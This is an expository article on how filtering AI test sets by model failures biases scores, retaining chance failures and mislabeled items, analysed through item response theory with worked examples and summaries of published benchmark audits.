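# Selection effects in test sets filtered by model failures: psychometric and item response theory views

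## How models are used to filter test sets, and what item response theory measures

Researchers measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do with test sets, which are collections of questions with known answers. Each question, together with its answer key, is called an item. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Since the late 2010s, many test makers have kept only the items that existing models get wrong. The result is a model-filtered test set, and the models used to select its items are its filter models. Item response theory is a standard way to describe how this selection affects a test. It comes from psychometrics, the statistics of testing, and is based on the idea that each item has measurable properties of its own.

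### Why and how test makers filter

Scores near the maximum no longer separate models. If two models score 97% and 98% on 1,000 items, they both answered at least 950 of the same items correctly, and those items do not help compare them. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) judged that many language-understanding test sets were already roughly in this state. Models also reach this point sooner than they used to. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) estimate that models took about 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet, a collection of images. GLUE, a suite of language tasks released in 2018, needed a harder successor within about a year.

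One remedy, which requires no new questions, is to delete the items that are easy for models from an existing test set. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) do this in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* with AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the items whose answers simple classifiers predict most reliably.

Test makers can instead have people write items until a model fails. Nie and colleagues gave each writer a short passage and a target label, and asked for a statement that the passage proves, contradicts or leaves open, depending on the label. The writer saw the model's prediction and kept trying until the model chose the wrong label or the tries ran out (five in the first round of collection, ten later). Other people then checked the label, and only confirmed failures could enter the test set. The model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of all examples,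 and the checkers confirmed about half of those disagreements as model errors. *Beat the AI* (2020) describes the same approach for reading comprehension, where the model fails if its answer shares too few words with the writer's.

The third approach is to invite submissions and admit only those that models fail. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each question on several leading models before expert review, and about 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter.

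### The case for filtering

People who filter test sets argue that models solve many of the discarded items by shortcuts, so an unfiltered set overstates the models' ability. In some question-answering sets, for example, answering "2" to every "How much?" question gives surprisingly high accuracy (Meta AI, 2020).

Le Bras and colleagues support this argument with results mostly from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing gets about a third right. They trained RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, on the second sentences alone, and it reached 72.0% accuracy. Without the first sentences, it could not have judged how the two related, so it must have relied on regularities in how people write the second one.

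After filtering, that partial-input model dropped to 48.5%. RoBERTa with both sentences dropped from 92.6% to 62.6%, while the human score fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. The model had appeared to beat people by 4.5 points but now trailed them by 15.2. Filtering also shrank the training data, which could explain part of the drop, but RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample of the original data of the same size. The result was similar for images, where the best ImageNet classifier in the study fell from 84.4% to 63.5%.

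To check whether the deleted pairs had carried shortcuts, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more mildly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a separate set designed to catch models that judge by shared words. On pairs where the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first without following from it, accuracy was 28.2% with the full training data, 46.3% with the filtered data and 19.6% with a random subset of the same size. The differences were small on several other diagnostic sets. The HANS result is good evidence that filtering removed something harmful to learn from, but weaker evidence that the filtered set is better for measuring models, because a set that trains models well may not rank them well.

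The ten-point fall in the human score suggests that the filtered set is harder for people too. Le Bras and colleagues also acknowledge that the algorithm may delete items that are easy for reasons other than dataset artifacts.

The other reason to filter is that a test on which current models do badly leaves room to measure improvement. Nie and colleagues propose updating the test indefinitely by training a stronger model on the failures, having writers look for new items it gets wrong, and repeating the process, so that the test gets harder as models improve.

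### Item response theory from the beginning

Both arguments rely on the idea of a hard item, which accuracy alone can't define. Item response theory (IRT) provides a definition through a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' ability and items' properties from a table of right and wrong answers. Livingston notes in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* that many large-scale testing programs use IRT to construct and score their tests. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied it to evaluating language software, which they say had not been done before.

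IRT assigns each test-taker a single number, its ability. Here the test-takers are usually AI models, and a higher number means a better chance of answering correctly. Each item gets a curve that gives the chance of a correct answer at every level of ability. In the four-parameter version, which Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, trace to Barton and Lord (1981), the curve is

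P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

The part 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b))) is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as ability rises. Multiplying it by (d − c) and adding c squeezes the S into the band between c and d. The four letters describe the item:

- b is the difficulty, the ability level at which the curve is steepest. At that level the chance of success is halfway between c and d.
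- a is the discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. The slope at the steepest point is a(d − c)/4.
- c is the guessing parameter, the chance that an arbitrarily weak model gets the item right. With four answer options it is often near 0.25, though Land and Bikel point out that it can be lower when a tempting wrong option draws models in.
- d is the ceiling parameter, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key.

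Psychometricians added d to allow for careless slips by able people. On AI test sets, d can also account for wrong answer keys, which a strong model will rarely match. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues call their version "feasibility" and use it to cap every model's chance of success on items that no model can be expected to solve.

Setting d = 1 gives the three-parameter version, c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b))), which assumes that a sufficiently strong model always matches the key. Setting c = 0 as well gives the two-parameter version.

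Lalor and colleagues draw an example curve for an item with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1. For a model of ability −2, the S-shaped part is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 0.119, so the chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.119 = 0.34. For a model of ability 2, the S-shaped part is 0.881 and the chance is 0.91. If the ceiling d is lowered to 0.5 and the other parameters stay the same, the weaker model's chance falls to 0.28 and the stronger model's to 0.47, and no model's chance can exceed 0.5, whatever its ability.

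Abilities and item parameters can't be observed directly, so a fitting program looks for the values that make the recorded table of answers most probable, often slightly favoring moderate values. The standard version of item response theory assumes that one number is enough to describe a test-taker and that, once ability is fixed, success on one item is independent of success on another.

The curves make the headroom argument exact. In the two-parameter version, an item yields a²P(1 − P) of information about a model's ability, a formula Rodriguez and colleagues use to choose which items to label. An item that the model solves half the time yields 0.25a², while one it solves 97% of the time yields 0.029a², less than an eighth as much. Replacing easy items with harder ones therefore sharpens a test, but only up to a point, because the formula is symmetric and an item the model solves 3% of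 the time yields as little information as one it solves 97% of the time.

### Ability against plain accuracy

Accuracy counts every item equally but IRT does not, so two test-takers with the same total can get different ability estimates. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) gives a five-item example in which three people each answer three items correctly. The person with the highest IRT-based score missed the hardest item, while the person in second place got it right. This is because all five items have guessing parameters of about 0.25, so a correct answer on a hard item is weak evidence of ability when it comes from someone who misses easier ones.

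Accuracy also depends on the mix of items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a mathematics test with too much easy algebra. The test overstates how well a model will do on a harder mix, even though the model's behavior on each item is the same in both. As a hypothetical example, a model that solves 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones scores 82% if four fifths of the items are easy and 43% if four fifths are hard. A filter can produce a drop of that size without any change in the model.

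Lalor and colleagues show on real data how accuracy differs from ability. They fitted IRT curves to the answers of nearly 1,000 crowdworkers on each of two samples of SNLI pairs, then scored a neural network on the same scale. On one group of pairs where the right answer was "implies", the network's accuracy was 96.5%, but its ability was −0.13, slightly below the average crowdworker, because people found those items easy too. On contradictions, its accuracy was 87.9% for pairs whose label all five original annotators had agreed on and 78.9% for pairs where only four had, but its estimated ability was higher on the second group, at 1.78 compared with 1.54.

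Accuracy is still useful for ranking models. Rodriguez and colleagues took the answers of 161 systems to a reading-comprehension set, drew pairs of non-overlapping samples of items, and ranked the systems on each sample. They found that rankings by IRT ability agreed with each other more closely than rankings by accuracy did, especially when the samples were small, but they described the improvement as modest. For judging a filter, IRT's more important advantage is that it describes the items as well as the models.

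Only relative positions on the ability scale have meaning. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so, as Land and Bikel note, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. For example, adding 5 turns an ability of 2 and a difficulty of 0 into 7 and 5, and the chance of a correct answer stays the same. Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by the same positive constant also changes no prediction, provided the discriminations are divided by that constant. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, typically so that the test-takers in the fit have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of that group, which was American crowdworkers for Lalor and colleagues and 114 AI models for Land and Bikel. An ability of 0 therefore represents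 a different level of skill on each of these scales, and it doesn't mean an absence of skill on either.

The same holds for difficulty. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a shared repository of evaluation results, could compare GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, with Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle test, because a single fit put both on one scale. The puzzles came out harder and more varied, and the authors expect GPQA to go quickly from hard to saturated. If the analysts had added much stronger models and reset the average ability to zero, every item in both sets would have received a lower difficulty, even though the questions were the same.

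In IRT, the probability that a model fails an item is 1 − P, which is computed from the model's ability and the item's parameters a, b, c and d. A test maker who filters has to reason in the other direction, inferring what she can about the item from the model's failure. She sees that the model's answer did not match the key, often on a single attempt, and she knows none of those five values.

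## Why selecting on failures keeps mislabeled items and chance failures

A test maker can work out which kinds of item a filter will collect on average without knowing any of those values. The derivation uses only the chance, for each item, that the model's answer matches the key on a single attempt, and it holds whether or not that chance follows an IRT curve.

### The filter model's second attempt

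Suppose a model attempts every item in a large pool once, and the test maker keeps the items it fails. Let p_i be the model's chance of success on item i, and let m be the average of these chances over the pool, which is the model's expected accuracy. The model fails item i with probability 1 − p_i, so it fails a share 1 − m of the pool on average. If a second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of failing item i and then solving it is (1 − p_i)p_i. The expected score on the second attempt is therefore the average of (1 − p_i)p_i divided by 1 − m. The average of p_i² equals m² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the chances, or their average squared distance from m. This gives

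rerun score = (m − m² − Var(p)) / (1 − m) = m − Var(p) / (1 − m)

The model's first score on the kept items was zero because only items it failed were kept. Its score then rises to this value even though the model has not changed.

If the model is equally likely to solve every item, the variance is zero and the rerun score is m. A model that solves 77% of such a pool also solves 77% of its failures when rerun, because it failed those items only by chance. If the model is deterministic, every p_i is 0 or 1, the variance reaches its maximum of m(1 − m), and the rerun score is zero. Between these extremes, the rerun score is higher when the model's chance of solving each item varies less across items.

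This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme noisy result to give a less extreme one when measured again. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) describes a close precedent in image recognition. Researchers had rebuilt the ImageNet test set by choosing new images according to how often crowdworkers agreed that each image fitted its label. They estimated that rate from only a few workers per image, so some images passed partly by luck and were less clear than their recorded rates suggested. In the paper's simulations of this procedure, the drop in model accuracy from the old set to the replica grew from 12% with ten workers per image to 14% with five.

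A related effect, the winner's curse, comes from selecting models instead of items. Part of the top model's lead on a leaderboard is usually luck, so its score overstates its performance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that this inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 test sets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study the same problem when developers try many prompts on the same items and report the best result.

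Filtering items by a model's failures makes that model look worse than it is, which is the opposite of the winner's curse. A larger pool doesn't reduce this bias, because the number of items doesn't appear in the rerun formula. The winner's curse, by contrast, shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, as Xu and colleagues show.

### How the share of wrong keys grows

Bayes' rule gives the share of mislabeled items among those the filter keeps. If a share s of the pool is mislabeled, and the model matches a wrong key with average chance w, then

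mislabeled share after filtering = s(1 − w) / (1 − m)

Keeping only the items a model fails multiplies the share of mislabeled items by (1 − w)/(1 − m), where w is the rate at which the model matches wrong keys and m is the rate at which it matches keys overall. The share rises whenever w is less than m. This is normally the case, because a model matches a wrong key only by a lucky guess or by making the same mistake as the item's writer. A better filter model makes the problem worse. With w = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.8 for a model that matches half the keys in the pool and 9 for one that matches 90% of them.

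As a hypothetical example, take a pool of 1,000 items of three kinds:

| Kind of item | Items in pool | Chance of success | Kept after one failure | Kept after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.09 |
| Hard | 250 | 0.40 | 150 | 54 |
| Mislabeled | 50 | 0.10 | 45 | 36.45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.77 (average) | 230 | 90.54 |

Selecting on one failure removes 95% of the easy items but only 10% of the mislabeled ones, so the mislabeled share rises from 5% to 19.6%. To bring it back to 5%, reviewers would have to remove nearly four in five of the mislabeled items without discarding any good ones.

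Items with debatable keys accumulate in the same way. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish careless mislabeling from unclear instructions and from legitimate disagreement, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". A model that consistently answers according to one reasonable interpretation fails whenever the key reflects the other, and the filter keeps the item. Bowman and Dahl suggest discarding such items during validation or accepting several answers.

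An item with a success chance of 0.1 may be very hard or mislabeled, and the model's failures alone can't show which. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, studied the same problem in training data for image classifiers. They made some images harder to learn and gave others wrong labels, each to several degrees, and compared measures for detecting the wrong labels. Common measures such as the classifier's loss, which is its penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction, rose with both hardness and mislabeling. The only measure that rose with mislabeling but not with hardness was the distance between the classifier's internal representation of an image and the average for its labeled class. A filter that records only right and wrong answers lacks the information needed to calculate this distance.

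### Inflated early gains and capped later scores

If the model in the example attempts its 230 failures again, it should solve about 33 of the easy items, 60 of the hard ones and 4 or 5 of the mislabeled ones. That is a score of 42.5%, up from 0%. The rerun formula gives the same result, with m = 0.77 and a variance of 0.0794.

Now suppose a better model has success chances of 0.97 on easy items, 0.5 on hard ones and still 0.1 on mislabeled ones. It scores 49.3% on the filtered set. The filter model's official score there is zero, but it would score 42.5% if it were run again, so only 6.8 of the 49.3 points come from the new model being better.

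On the full pool, the same improvement raises the score by 3.9 points, from 77.0% to 80.9%. The real gain is larger on the filtered set because the new model improved most on hard items, which make up 65% of the filtered set but only 25% of the pool. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that the score gap between two models is the average of their gaps at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of the test's items at that level. The gains of 6.8 points on the filtered set and 3.9 points on the full pool are therefore both correct for their mix of items, while the 42.5 points are an error on any mix.

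Requiring more than one failure reduces chance failures but raises the share of mislabeled items. If the test maker keeps only items that the model fails three times in a row, almost no easy items survive and the rerun score drops to 28.0%, but the mislabeled share rises to 40.3%. After ten failures, about 19 items would remain, and 92% of them would be mislabeled. The 92% figure depends on the pool having no correctly keyed items harder than the mislabeled ones. Correctly keyed items that the model never solves would survive every round and keep the mislabeled share lower.

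Wrong answer keys limit what later models can score. A model that always gives the true answer scores 95% on the full pool, 80.4% on the set filtered by one failure, and at most 59.7% on the set filtered by three. Someone who takes 100% as the maximum would conclude that this model fails at least 40% of the hardest questions.

Chance failures exaggerate the first gains after a test's release, and mislabeled items hold scores down as models approach the limit. In the set filtered by one failure, real progress takes place between 42.5% and 80.4%, about 38 points on a scale that appears to have 100. Repeating the filter reduces the error from chance failures but increases the error from mislabeled items, so a test maker can't remove both through repeated filtering alone.

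### Weaknesses peculiar to the filter model

The rerun formula covers differences between attempts by the same model. A filter also selects on weaknesses specific to the filter model, such as a gap in its training data. These failures recur when the filter model tries again but not when a different model takes the test.

A small extension of the derivation covers both. Let q_i be a second model's chance of success on item i, and let M be its average over the pool. By the same steps as before, its expected score on the filtered set is

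score of a second model = M − Cov(p, q) / (1 − m)

Cov(p, q) is the covariance of the two models' chances of success, which is large when they tend to succeed on the same items. If the models are identical, the covariance equals Var(p) and the formula reduces to the one for a rerun. If their chances have the same variance, the covariance can't exceed Var(p). The filter model's expected score on the filtered set is therefore no higher than that of any other model with the same average and variance on the pool.

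Two equally able models can score very differently on a test set filtered by one model's failures. Suppose two deterministic models each solve 77% of a pool of items, and their failures are unrelated. On the items the first model failed, the second scores 77%, while the first scores zero on every attempt. Rerunning the first model would not reveal this effect. To detect it, the test maker needs to test a model of similar ability that wasn't used for filtering.

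Bowman and Dahl's main objection to filtering is that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test, because a new model can rank first by making either fewer errors than the filter model or just different ones. The test lacks the items that would expose those different errors, since the filter model got them right. Developers could exploit this by training a model without any of the filter model's training data, so that the two make different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtering can remove all the items that test a skill the task requires, if the filter model has mastered that skill. A later model that lacked the skill would not score lower for it.

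They do agree that tests need difficult items. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They prefer to design harder items and check the labels thoroughly, without using a model's failures to decide which items to keep.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, describes a filter that worked for one model but not for another. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and tried to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the options without the question in eight random orders, and dropped the items it got right five or more times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was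 not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also from the options alone.

Run-to-run noise can't explain much of that gap, since each item had eight trials. But GPT-5.6 is also a stronger model, and the experiment doesn't separate greater ability from different weaknesses. Most of the other models Ovcharov tested stayed close to chance on the kept items once he corrected for answer-position bias. On the items excluded based on Haiku's results, eleven of twelve models scored between 51.8% and 78.9%. Models evidently share many shortcuts, so the covariance in the formula is well above zero. An equally able competing model will usually gain less than in the example with unrelated failures.

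### When item response theory corrects for the selection

Psychometricians can answer part of this argument. A filter changes accuracy by changing the mix of items, but IRT accounts for the mix. Suppose a model of ability 0 takes 100 items of difficulty −3 and 100 of difficulty 0, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. It should solve about 95 of the first group and 50 of the second, for an accuracy of 73%. If a filter removes the easier group, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, but its estimated ability is still about 0, because a model of ability 0 should solve half the items of difficulty 0. The estimate is less precise because there are fewer answers, but the choice of items doesn't bias it.

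This works only under two conditions. First, the model must not have been used to choose the items. The filter model's recorded answers to the kept items are all wrong, which would put its ability at the bottom of the scale. Second, the item difficulties must be estimated from responses other than those used for filtering.

An example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose ten models of known ability 0 each have an even chance on items of difficulty 0, and an analyst estimates each item's difficulty from their ten answers. Without selection, half the answers are right on average. If one of the ten was the filter model, every kept item includes its failure, and the expected share of right answers falls to 45%. This raises the estimated difficulty from 0 to about 0.2. With three filter models among the ten, the share falls to 35% and the estimated difficulty rises to about 0.6. A new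 model of ability 0 still solves half the items, but the analyst credits it with an ability of about 0.2 or 0.6. The bias shrinks as more models outside the filter contribute answers. If the analyst instead estimates the filter model's ability from the same kept items, much of the error goes into that estimate, which comes out far too low.

The theory of missing data explains when an analyst can ignore how items were chosen. Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, apply conditions from the statistician Donald Rubin to school tests in which a pupil's early answers decide whether harder or easier items follow. The main condition is that the choice may depend on recorded answers but not on unrecorded ones, and the other is that the parameters governing the choice have no fixed link to those being estimated. By the same reasoning, an analyst of a filtered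 set should keep the filter model's answers to the whole pool, including the discarded items. Without the discarded items, the table contains only the filter model's failures and can't be used to correct for the selection. Fresh responses are still safer because, as Eggen and Verhelst caution, meeting the conditions justifies the likelihood calculation but doesn't guarantee that the estimates converge on the true values.

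Test designers call the general problem capitalization on chance. It arises in adaptive testing, where a computer picks each item to suit the test-taker. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, point out that this procedure is likely to favor items whose estimation errors make them look better than they are. They propose cross-validation, which means checking the results on separate data. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations. When parameters were estimated from 500 test-takers, more than 90% of the items chosen at some ability levels had overestimated discriminations. The tests appeared to provide up to about 40% more information than they did, but the ability estimates were almost unbiased.

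That last result is less reassuring for filtered sets. Adaptive tests tend to select items with overestimated discrimination, which mainly affects the apparent precision. A filter tends to select items that looked harder than they are, and errors in difficulty directly cause errors in ability estimates. Olea and colleagues describe one remedy from earlier work that would suit filters well, which is to estimate the item parameters twice from separate data, then use one set of estimates to choose items and the other to score test-takers.

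The correction also assumes that the IRT model is right. If the tested models have different weaknesses, one ability number can't describe them all, and the estimate depends on whose weaknesses the filter selected for. An IRT model with the ceiling fixed at 1 also treats a mislabeled item as extremely hard, so a strong model that gives the true answer gets a lower ability estimate. Adding the ceiling parameter prevents this only if the data include models strong enough to solve the item if its key were correct. If every tested model fails an item, a low ceiling and a high difficulty fit the answers equally well.

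## What item response models find in existing test sets

How often models fail an item because its answer key is wrong varies between test sets, so the argument needs data. Vania and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2021 by fitting one IRT model to 29 English test sets. The models they tested date from 2018 to 2020, so their ranking of the test sets is out of date. The study is still relevant because test makers had used models to build several of the sets, and because it counted the items that every model failed.

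### Twenty-nine test sets on one scale

Vania and colleagues chose test sets that models had plausibly not solved, meaning that the best reported score was no more than three points above the human score. They trained 18 language models on each task: ALBERT-XXL, which was typically the strongest, two sizes each of RoBERTa and BERT, the multilingual XLM-R, and 12 deliberately weak MiniBERTas. Each model answered the items at five stages of training, which gave 90 responses per item. They included weak and partly trained models because IRT curves can fit poorly when all the test-takers are strong. They fitted the three-parameter IRT model, which fixes the ceiling at 1.

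To compare the sets, the study introduced a score called locally estimated headroom. This is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model, here ALBERT-XXL. If S stands for the S-shaped part of the curve at that ability, then

headroom = a(1 − c) × S(1 − S)

For an item with a discrimination of 2 and a guessing parameter of 0.25, S is 0.5 and the headroom is 0.375 when the item's difficulty equals the best model's ability. The headroom falls to 0.026 if the item is two units easier or harder. Headroom is therefore high for items on which a slightly better model would do noticeably better, and the hardest items are usually not among them.

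Vania and colleagues summarized each test set's headroom by its 75th percentile. Headroom was highest for Quoref, which tests whether a reader can track what a phrase refers to; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene; and MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time. It was lowest for SNLI, the related set MNLI, and CommitmentBank, and they judged all three saturated. When they repeated the fit without the four strongest models, the new headroom scores had a correlation of 0.955 with the original ones. But Quoref and HellaSwag were among the five test sets whose scores moved most, so their exact places are less certain than the overall pattern.

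Headroom correlated only weakly (0.21) with the gap between human and RoBERTa scores, so a test on which models trail people by a wide margin does not necessarily separate strong models from each other. Difficulty was not a reliable guide either. QuAIL and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions, were among the five hardest but had only moderate discrimination. The five sets whose answers are stretches of text from a passage discriminated best, but only two of them were among the hardest. Vania and colleagues caution that this format may discriminate well simply because it allows so many possible answers.

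Individual items show why difficulty can mislead. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the correct answer was "false" for all 20 of the hardest items and "true", the more common answer, for 19 of the 20 easiest. Some of that difficulty probably comes from models favoring the common answer. The hardest item in MC-TACO asks what time of day the Beatles gave a press conference, and its key marks all four options as plausible, including 6:00 AM. A model fails the item if it rejects 6:00 AM, as many people would.

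### Sets built with a model in the loop

HellaSwag, ANLI and WinoGrande illustrate three ways to build a test set with a model's help. HellaSwag's makers had a language model write wrong endings and kept the ones that fooled a classifier, so they filtered the answer options more than the questions. For ANLI, Nie and colleagues had people write items until a model failed. WinoGrande consists of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and its makers used AFLite to remove items whose answers simple classifiers could predict.

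| Test set | What the filter selected | RoBERTa | People | IRT result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Wrong answer options | 84.1% | 95.6% | Among the highest headroom |
| ANLI | Items that fooled a model | 50.8% | Not listed | Mostly hard, moderate discrimination |
| WinoGrande | Items without easy shortcuts | 77.3% | 94.0% | Hard for all models, fairly low discrimination |

HellaSwag separates strong models well even after filtering, but ANLI and WinoGrande show that filtering can make a set hard without making it especially discriminating. However, the three sets also differ in task, format and source, and Vania and colleagues did not compare any of them with an unfiltered version. Because they also did not check whether the sets measure the intended skills, they decline to recommend the sets with the most headroom as research targets.

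Another problem is that most of the responses came from model families that the filters had also used. RoBERTa models produced 70 of the 90 responses to each item, counting the MiniBERTas, which are small versions of RoBERTa. HellaSwag and the first round of ANLI used BERT as the filter, and WinoGrande and the later rounds of ANLI used RoBERTa. Vania and colleagues trained their own copies, but any weaknesses shared across a family would recur in those copies and make the filtered items look harder than they are for other models.

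Rodriguez and colleagues tested selection by difficulty more directly. They estimated item parameters from 80% of the systems submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test set. They then ranked the remaining systems on subsets of the items and compared the results with the ranking on the full set. Rankings from small subsets of the hardest items matched the full-set ranking less closely than those from small random subsets, while rankings from small subsets of the most discriminating items matched it more closely. These differences disappeared as the subsets grew.

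This experiment suggests that choosing the hardest items can weaken a ranking even when the difficulty estimates are good. Chance failures have little to do with this result, because many systems contributed to each estimate. On SQuAD 2.0, where about 80% of all responses were correct, nearly every system fails the hardest items, so these items provide little information about which system is better.

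### Items that every model fails

If all the models fail an item, their answers contain almost no information about the shape of its curve. Suppose 90 models with abilities between −2 and 2 all fail an item that can't be solved by guessing. The item could be very hard but correctly keyed, with a discrimination of 2, a difficulty of 5 and a ceiling of 1, which gives the strongest model a 0.25% chance of success. It could also be mislabeled, with a ceiling of 0.2%, in which case any discrimination and difficulty would fit the answers.

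Both curves give at least an 80% chance that all 90 models fail, so the data aren't enough to tell which is right. Their predictions differ only for much stronger models. A model of ability 7 would solve the item 98% of the time under the first curve and at most 0.2% of the time under the second.

Vania and colleagues report that an item's discrimination is unconstrained when all the models get it wrong or all get it right. A fitting program still returns a number, but it comes mainly from the program's starting assumptions. These unanimous items made up 4% of the data and appeared in 13 of the 29 sets. When the researchers refitted the curves without them, the sets' headroom scores barely changed, and the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.989.

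NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, had an unusually large share of items that every model failed, about 16%. It was also one of the five hardest sets. People matched its answer keys exactly only 46.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for RoBERTa, so some of these failures may come from keys that accept only one wording of a correct answer. The fitted item response model can't be used to confirm this, because its maximum probability of a correct answer was fixed at 1.

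Unanimous items did little harm in that study because they were rare, but a strict filter makes them the norm. If a test maker keeps only items that five models all failed, those models score zero on every item in the finished test. Their answers can't be used to estimate discrimination or identify wrong keys, so the test maker has to wait for other models to take the test.

Statistics that don't rely on fitted curves also can't distinguish a mislabeled item from a very hard one when every model fails it. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) scores each item by how consistently success on it goes together with success on other items. A wrong answer key tends to reverse this relationship and produce a negative score. But an item that every model fails has no variation in its results, so it scores zero in either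 case.

### Detecting wrong keys from the pattern of answers

Strong models should match a correct answer key more often than weak models. A wrong key can reverse this order, because strong models agree on the true answer while weak models sometimes match the key by guessing.

Rodriguez and colleagues allowed discrimination to be negative, so that the probability of a correct answer can fall as ability rises. In SQuAD 2.0, the item with the most negative discrimination is "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", with the answer key "demand for higher quality housing increased". To test whether negative discrimination identifies flawed items, they inspected 60 items in six groups of ten. Items with negative discrimination were flawed or wrong much more often than those with high discrimination. This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the three people who judged the items agreed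 only modestly.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar idea to nine test sets in mathematics, medicine, safety and other subjects. If success on every item depends on a single ability, a model that solves one item is probably stronger than average and so more likely to solve any other. No two items should then be negatively correlated. The researchers ranked items by their average correlation with the rest of the test, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each set. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the review found 16 flawed items that an earlier revision had missed.

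Many of these flaws were in the grading, not the answer key. For one GSM8K item, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Of the first 100 GSM8K items, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading problems. Grading errors and wrong keys have the same effect on a filter, because both make a model fail an item it answered correctly. Such errors can also reorder models on a nearly solved test. Truong and colleagues note that an earlier correction of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

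Land and Bikel carried out the largest of these studies in 2026, with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven test sets. Most of the items show two or more replies to a request, and the key marks the best one. The rest are multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items that agreed with the overall ranking, so that wrong keys would have little influence on the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling set to 1 and once with it set to 0.

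Success rises with ability when the ceiling is 1. When the ceiling is 0, the formula becomes c(1 − S), so success falls from the guessing rate toward zero as ability increases. Suppose a model of ability −2 matches the key and a model of ability 2 doesn't, on a two-option item with a discrimination of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a guessing parameter of 0.5. The probability of this pattern is 0.03 under the rising curve and 0.41 under the falling curve. Land and Bikel fit the other three parameters separately for each ceiling, then rank the items by how much better the falling curve explains all the models' answers.

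They compared this ranking with simpler ones. The percentages below are the shares of mislabeled items among the top 200, excluding items whose answer key was subjective.

| Ranking method | Mislabeled items in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Falling curve compared with rising curve | 95.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 91.5% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 73.5% |

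The lower two rows matter most for filtering because their rankings use only failures. The last row ranks items by how many models failed them, and nearly three quarters of the items at the top were mislabeled. Across all the items that Land and Bikel fitted, only about 6% or 7% were mislabeled or a matter of taste. Failure is therefore a sign of a wrong answer key, and failure by the strongest models is a better sign. A test maker who keeps the items that the best available models fail is using a rule very close to one that finds wrong keys with 91.5% precision.

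That figure doesn't apply to every filtered set. It describes the 200 most suspicious items in a pool of about 19,000, most of which were easy for strong models. In a harder pool, the strongest models will fail more correctly keyed items. GPQA Diamond, the expert-written science set, had only one item in the top 200 of the falling-curve ranking and six among the 874 items the method flagged in total. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's keys were correct and treated all six as false alarms. On these items, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones chose the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key.

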